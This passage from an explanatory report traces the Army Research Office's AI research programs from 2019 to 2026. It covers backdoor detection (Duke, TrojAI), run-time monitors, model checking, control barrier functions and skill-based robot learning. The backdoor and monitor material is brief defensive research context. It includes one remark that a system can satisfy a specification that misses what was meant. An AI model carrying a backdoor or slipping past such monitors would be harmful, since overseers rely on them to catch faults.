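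A defense that searches for triggers can't prove that a network is safe, because it may miss kinds of triggers it wasn't built to find. In April 2021, ARO awarded Neil Gong, also at Duke, $360,000 over three years to develop learning methods that are provably secure against several types of attack, according to the Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (2021). A proof can cover every attack within stated limits, but an attacker may still exceed those limits.

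ARO also helped another agency with the problem. In May 2019 it issued the *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI*, a call for research proposals on detecting backdoors in AI systems. TrojAI was a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

### A manager and a new name

Fields was running Intelligent Systems by 21 January 2020, when the Army publicized the Duke project. ARO's review of fiscal 2018, dated September 2019, lists managers for the other three computing programs but none for Intelligent Systems. ARO therefore probably filled the post in 2019, about two years after it first advertised the program. The small Duke grant is the earliest that can be tied to the new program with reasonable confidence.

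In April 2020 ARO amended its *Broad Agency Announcement for Fundamental Research* (2017) to rename the program Advanced Learning and rewrite its description, removing the references to Deep Blue and AlphaGo. ARO now credited machine learning with great progress in classification, language processing and learning tasks, but noted that most intelligent systems still worked only on short missions in tightly controlled settings. It wanted systems that could operate for long periods in an "open world", where they would meet objects, activities and situations absent from their training.

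The 2017 description had two thrusts, and the new one had four. The new description's first thrust was still learning theory, but with more emphasis on learning continuously without losing old knowledge. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task damages performance on an earlier one. A robot that learns to cross snow, for example, might get worse at crossing sand. The second covered how a system should store its experiences, combine them with information from people and sensors, and use them to make decisions.

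The other two thrusts were interaction and assured operations. Interaction covered robots that work alongside people and software agents that cooperate over poor or insecure communication links. Assured operations covered ways to test a learning system and keep it safe while it continues to learn. ARO considered two existing tools useful but insufficient. Control barrier functions are mathematical conditions that keep a machine out of unsafe states, and model checking is an automated search for ways a design could break a stated rule. Both depend on a description of the machine and its surroundings, and in an open world that description may be wrong.

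The division's list of programs had changed too. It no longer included Information Assurance, which the National Academies had praised most highly less than two years earlier, although the division's introduction still included plans for research on cyber defense. A new program, Intelligent Information Systems, was led by Purush Iyer, who had headed ARO's Network Sciences Division in 2018. It covered reasoning about networks from incomplete data, game theory for security, and language processing. With its addition, the descriptions of two of the division's four programs mentioned machine learning.

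## Learning in open worlds and the safety of AI systems, 2021 to 2026

In November 2021 the Army Research Office amended its announcement again. Two of the four programs under computing now dealt mainly with AI, and a third, Computational Architectures and Visualization, had stopped accepting proposals. Three years earlier, the National Academies panel had urged that program to study special-purpose processors for machine learning. ARO gave no reason in the announcement for closing the program to proposals, and still listed "new computing architectures" among the branch's aims.

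### Where the computing programs went

Information Assurance had moved to ARO's Network Sciences Branch, with Cliff Wang still in charge. It kept its research on wireless security, cyber deception and moving target defense. It also had a thrust called Trusted Learning for Cyber Autonomy, on machines that could detect an attack during a mission, repair themselves and keep going. ARO was concerned that testing a system before deployment does little to help once an enemy has tampered with it. The move took some of ARO's research on safe AI out of the computing branch.

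Purush Iyer's program, now called Knowledge Systems, covered the same subjects as his 2020 program and added a thrust called Engineering AI Systems. MaryAnne Fields's program had become Advanced Learning Intelligent Cyber Physical Systems. A cyber physical system, such as a robot, uses software to sense and act on the physical world.

By December 2024 the Army Research Laboratory no longer grouped ARO's topics by branch. Its *Current Research Topics for the DEVCOM ARL BAA For Foundational Research* (2024) lists 35 ARO topics alphabetically, including a catch-all topic. Twelve are labeled "computer science", but the label is a loose guide to subject matter, since it is applied to atomic physics and solid mechanics but not to computational mathematics.

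| Program | November 2021 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational Architectures and Visualization | Computing; closed to proposals | Not listed |
| Information Processing and Fusion | Computing; Hamid Krim | John Hyatt |
| Knowledge Systems | Computing; Purush Iyer | Robert St. Amant |
| Advanced Learning Intelligent Cyber Physical Systems | Computing; MaryAnne Fields | MaryAnne Fields |
| Information Assurance | Network Sciences; Cliff Wang | Paul Yu |

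Every surviving program in the table except Fields's had a new manager. Much of the text carried over word for word, even though ARO's managers set their own topics. The fusion program now called for methods that went beyond finding correlations to account for causes, logic and physics. Information Assurance had dropped its thrust on moving target defense, which ARO had sought since at least 2012, and added the search for weaknesses in neural networks.

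ARO still wanted new computing hardware, but mostly through its electronics and materials topics. Its optoelectronics program asked for components for processors that compute with light, including switches about 5 microns in size. Its materials design program was interested in soft materials that could act as neural networks. The old architecture program's research on scheduling, parallel software and the display of large data sets had no obvious successor.

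The Army Research Laboratory had not posted a newer list of topics on the federal grants website by mid-2026, though those on its own site may have changed.

### Safety as an engineering problem

In the Knowledge Systems program, ARO called AI systems "insular, brittle" and dependent on huge amounts of data. It wanted the science needed for "AI safety", by which it meant specifications for combining learned components, run-time monitoring, self-repair and reasoning. In this engineering sense, a system built from learned parts is safe if it does its job without causing an accident. This leaves out much of what other researchers include in the term, such as the risk that a very capable AI will pursue goals its designers didn't intend.

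Programmers can build large systems from small parts by giving each part a contract, which states what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For example, a robot's camera software might guarantee distances accurate to within 0.2 m, assuming daylight, and its steering software might guarantee that the robot will avoid walls, assuming distances accurate to within 0.5 m. The camera software's guarantee satisfies the steering software's assumption, so the robot should avoid walls in daylight. Engineers can work this out without testing every combination of image and steering command.

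A neural network rarely comes with such a contract. Its designers may know that it was right in 99 percent of their tests, but that figure applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If a robot needs ten such networks to be right at once, and their errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 90 percent of the time. The errors may not be independent, however, because fog could blind a camera and its backup together.

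ARO pointed to model cards and data sheets as a start. These are short documents about a model's intended use and the data behind it. They help a person decide whether to use the model, but they are usually too informal for other software to check.

By 2024 Knowledge Systems had also taken up an earlier step, turning a vague request into a formal specification. A request like "don't alarm civilians" is harder to formalize than "stay 2 m from walls," and a system can perfectly satisfy a specification that doesn't capture what was meant. ARO suggested that the lack of a general solution might help explain why some high-stakes fields, such as clinical medicine, had been slow to adopt AI.

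Run-time monitoring checks for failures while the robot is operating. A small separate program might compare the camera's distance estimate with a laser's and stop the robot if they differ by more than 0.5 m. The monitor is much simpler than the network, so engineers can check it more thoroughly. But it detects only the faults its rule covers, and it must detect them quickly, because a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 1.5 m in half a second. Stopping may also be the wrong response if the robot is under fire.

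Model checking is an automated search for design flaws, done before the mission. It might check a design against the rule "never drive with the ramp down". A design with ten on-off settings has at most 1,024 states to search, but one with 50 can have about a quadrillion, so for large designs the software has to check whole groups of states at once.

### Keeping a robot away from a wall

A control barrier function limits what a machine may do from moment to moment. Engineers choose a quantity h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. They then require

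dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that they choose. When h is large, the machine may move quickly toward danger. As h shrinks, the machine must slow down, and at h = 0 it may go no closer.

Take a robot that is 5 m from a wall and must stay at least 2 m away. Here h is the distance to the wall minus 2 m, so h = 3. If the robot approaches at speed v, then h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 3 m/s. If it always drives at the limit, this happens:

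| Time | Distance from wall | h | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m/s |
| 1 s | 3.10 m | 1.10 m | 1.10 m/s |
| 2 s | 2.41 m | 0.41 m | 0.41 m/s |
| 3 s | 2.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m/s |

The robot keeps getting closer to the 2 m line but never crosses it, because h shrinks at a rate proportional to its size (h = 3e^(−t)) and so never reaches zero. A larger α would let the robot approach faster at first and brake harder later.

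The method suits a robot that is still learning. Its learned controller can command any speed, and a filter changes only the commands that violate the condition. If the controller commands 4 m/s when the limit is 3 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 3 m/s. The robot can learn by trial and error without hitting the wall, even if its controller is bad.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true, and one of them is that the robot knows where the wall is. If the robot's sensor overestimates the distance by 0.5 m, the robot will end up about 1.5 m from the wall.

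Another assumption is that the robot can slow down as fast as the limit falls. If the brakes can reduce its speed by only 1 m/s each second, the robot needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s and will end up half a meter from the wall. Engineers can prevent this by including speed in the definition of h, but they need to know how quickly the robot can brake, which ice or wear can change.

The wall also has to stay still. If it is really a truck approaching at 1 m/s, and the filter doesn't account for its motion, the gap will fall below 2 m in about 1.4 seconds.

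In 2021 ARO still considered barrier functions and model checking insufficient by themselves. It also wanted systems that could notice changes in themselves and their surroundings, such as worn brakes or an approaching truck, and adapt in time. It asked as well for planning methods that could balance conflicting objectives. For example, a robot has to move to deliver supplies, but moving puts it at risk of hitting a wall.

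In its 2024 description of Fields's program, ARO no longer mentioned barrier functions or model checking. It now asked how a sudden or gradual change in one component affects the whole system. It still wanted performance guarantees, so it had probably widened the problem without abandoning those methods.

### One network or a library of skills

Other additions to Fields's program in 2024 dealt with how robots should learn and work with others. One was ad hoc teamwork, in which people and machines that have never trained together join up for a task and then separate. A robot might have to work with another company's robot that learned differently and pursues different rewards. ARO also wanted robots to learn from signals people give unintentionally. If a soldier steps back from a robot, for example, the robot may be able to learn how close to come.

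The most debatable addition was about end-to-end learning, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into actions. ARO wrote that this might be important for some uses but "may not be an effective approach" for the complex environments of most battlefields. It preferred systems that learn basic actions separately and then combine them.

Suppose a robot has to clear a crate from a doorway. It might have separate skills for grasping, carrying and putting down. Each skill has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true when it ends. Grasping requires an empty hand and a crate within reach, and should end with the crate in the hand, which is what carrying requires. These conditions are much like the contracts in Knowledge Systems. A robot with ten skills has 100,000 possible sequences of five steps. Most will be useless, but the robot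 doesn't have to learn each sequence from scratch. Engineers can also see which step failed when something goes wrong.

The approach has drawbacks, however. Someone has to choose the skills or find a way for the robot to discover them. Errors also compound, so if each step works 95 percent of the time, a ten-step task will work only about 60 percent of the time unless the robot can recover from mistakes. And a skill that signals only "crate in hand" may leave out that the crate is slipping, which a single network could detect and correct.

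Research since 2024 has strengthened the case for end-to-end learning. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of large pretrained models for robots, describes fleets of robots that improve by practicing on their own and predicting their own rewards. It also cites navigation models that continue to learn in open-world settings by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. A single large model can therefore keep learning after it leaves the laboratory.

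ARO helped pay for the research behind *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a paper from the University of Texas at Austin on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The paper's full title describes these models as "natural continual learners" when they train by reinforcement learning. This bears on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, which ARO had treated as a major obstacle. If large pretrained models can keep learning with a simple method, ARO may need fewer new theories of continual learning than it expected in 2021.

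*An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) also supports ARO's caution, noting that many continual learning methods still assume fairly structured conditions. Its system works more as ARO suggested. When a robot meets a task it has no method for, the system starts a learning process and stores the result as a reusable skill.

Cyber defense raises a similar problem. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), an ARO-supported study from October, compared automated attackers, which are used to test networks, across several environments. Its title suggests that the best design depends on the environment.

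ARO's 2024 judgment now looks too pessimistic about what end-to-end systems can learn, but its preference for separate skills is still reasonable for safety reasons. Practice requires repeated attempts, which a robot can't make if an enemy destroys it on the first one. An army also needs to know what a robot will do before deploying it beside soldiers, and separate skills are easier to specify and test. A system can also combine the two approaches, using a large end-to-end model to supply individual skills and a simpler program to check how they fit together.

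### Whose money is it?

It is hard to tell which ARO program paid for a particular study. *Simple Recipe Works* acknowledges ARO along with the National Science Foundation, Lockheed Martin, Amazon and others, but gives only an award number for ARO's support. Fields's program is the most likely source because the paper's subject fits it. The paper also credits the Office of Naval Research with an award whose number begins with W911NF, the prefix of the Army contracting office that handles ARO's awards. The paper may have named the wrong sponsor, but the prefix doesn't prove that ARO was involved, because the same office also makes awards for other organizations.

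Prairie View A&M University, a historically Black institution in Texas, received $9.9 million over five years for a new center to research AI in manufacturing, communications and cybersecurity. The university's *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense* (2026) credits the US Army Materiel Command and does not mention ARO. The credit is weak evidence of who runs the grant, because the federal grants website also lists the Army Research Laboratory's own announcement under Materiel Command.

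ARO probably does not manage the center. The award closely matches the terms of the Department of War's *Pilot Program to Increase Research Capacity at Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026), which offered five grants of up to $10 million over five years. Applicants had to put a senior university leader in charge, and Prairie View's vice president for research leads its center. The Army Research Laboratory administers the pilot with money from the Pentagon's research and engineering office. North Carolina A&T State University won $10 million under the same pilot in August 2026, and HigherGov's *W911NF261A279* (2026), a copy of the federal award record, lists the laboratory as the funding office.

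The Army Research Office's own centers program for historically Black and tribal colleges funds three centers, but Prairie View alone will receive more each year than all three together. The pilot also has a different main purpose, which is to help universities reach the top research category in a national classification. Its measures include doctorates, student enrollment and new grants. Prairie View's center is therefore weak evidence of which AI research ARO's managers would choose.

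### Classified research at universities

In May 2026, ARO announced a larger change to its own work, the Trusted Partner Program, which will pay universities and other research institutions for sensitive work ranging from basic science to advanced technology development. In 2021, ARO had excluded proposals focused on specific devices or components. According to the Army Research Laboratory, the program will handle projects classified up to Top Secret and restricted unclassified work. Information sciences is one of the program's six fields, and applied AI is among the areas that cut across them.

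ARO plans to choose its partners in advance and give them umbrella contracts, so that it can order projects quickly when a need arises. The agreements will last five years, with a possible extension of five more. The U.S. Army's *Trusted Partner Program* (2026), an official forecast of the competition, lists five expected awards and describes them as procurement contracts. Under such a contract, the Army buys work that it has specified, whereas a grant usually lets a professor pursue a question that he or she proposed.

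By mid-June the Army had answered questions about a draft request for proposals and was still preparing the final version, according to GovContractFinder's *Trusted Partner Program* (2026), a copy of the contracting notice.

Some research on safe AI needs secrecy. A university team can't test a learning radio against an enemy's real jamming methods if it isn't allowed to know them, and publishing a working attack on an Army robot would help the enemy. Meaghan Pimsler, who manages the program, said it would allow "urgently needed research at higher security tiers". ARO also plans to help students and early-career researchers get security clearances, which could give the Army more scientists who understand both current AI and military problems.

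But secrecy makes research harder to check. Outsiders could see the limits of Duke's defense against backdoors because the team published its tests. If a similar defense existed only in a classified report, far fewer people could find its flaws, and researchers elsewhere might repeat its mistakes. Security clearances generally require US citizenship, so many foreign graduate students could not take part. Students who did take part might be unable to show their best work to a future employer.

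The program is small compared with the laboratory's ordinary announcement, with five expected awards rather than 2,000. The greater risk is that classified projects will gradually take money and managers' time from open ones. The Army did not give a budget for the program in its forecast or say whether the money would be new or come from ARO's existing funds.
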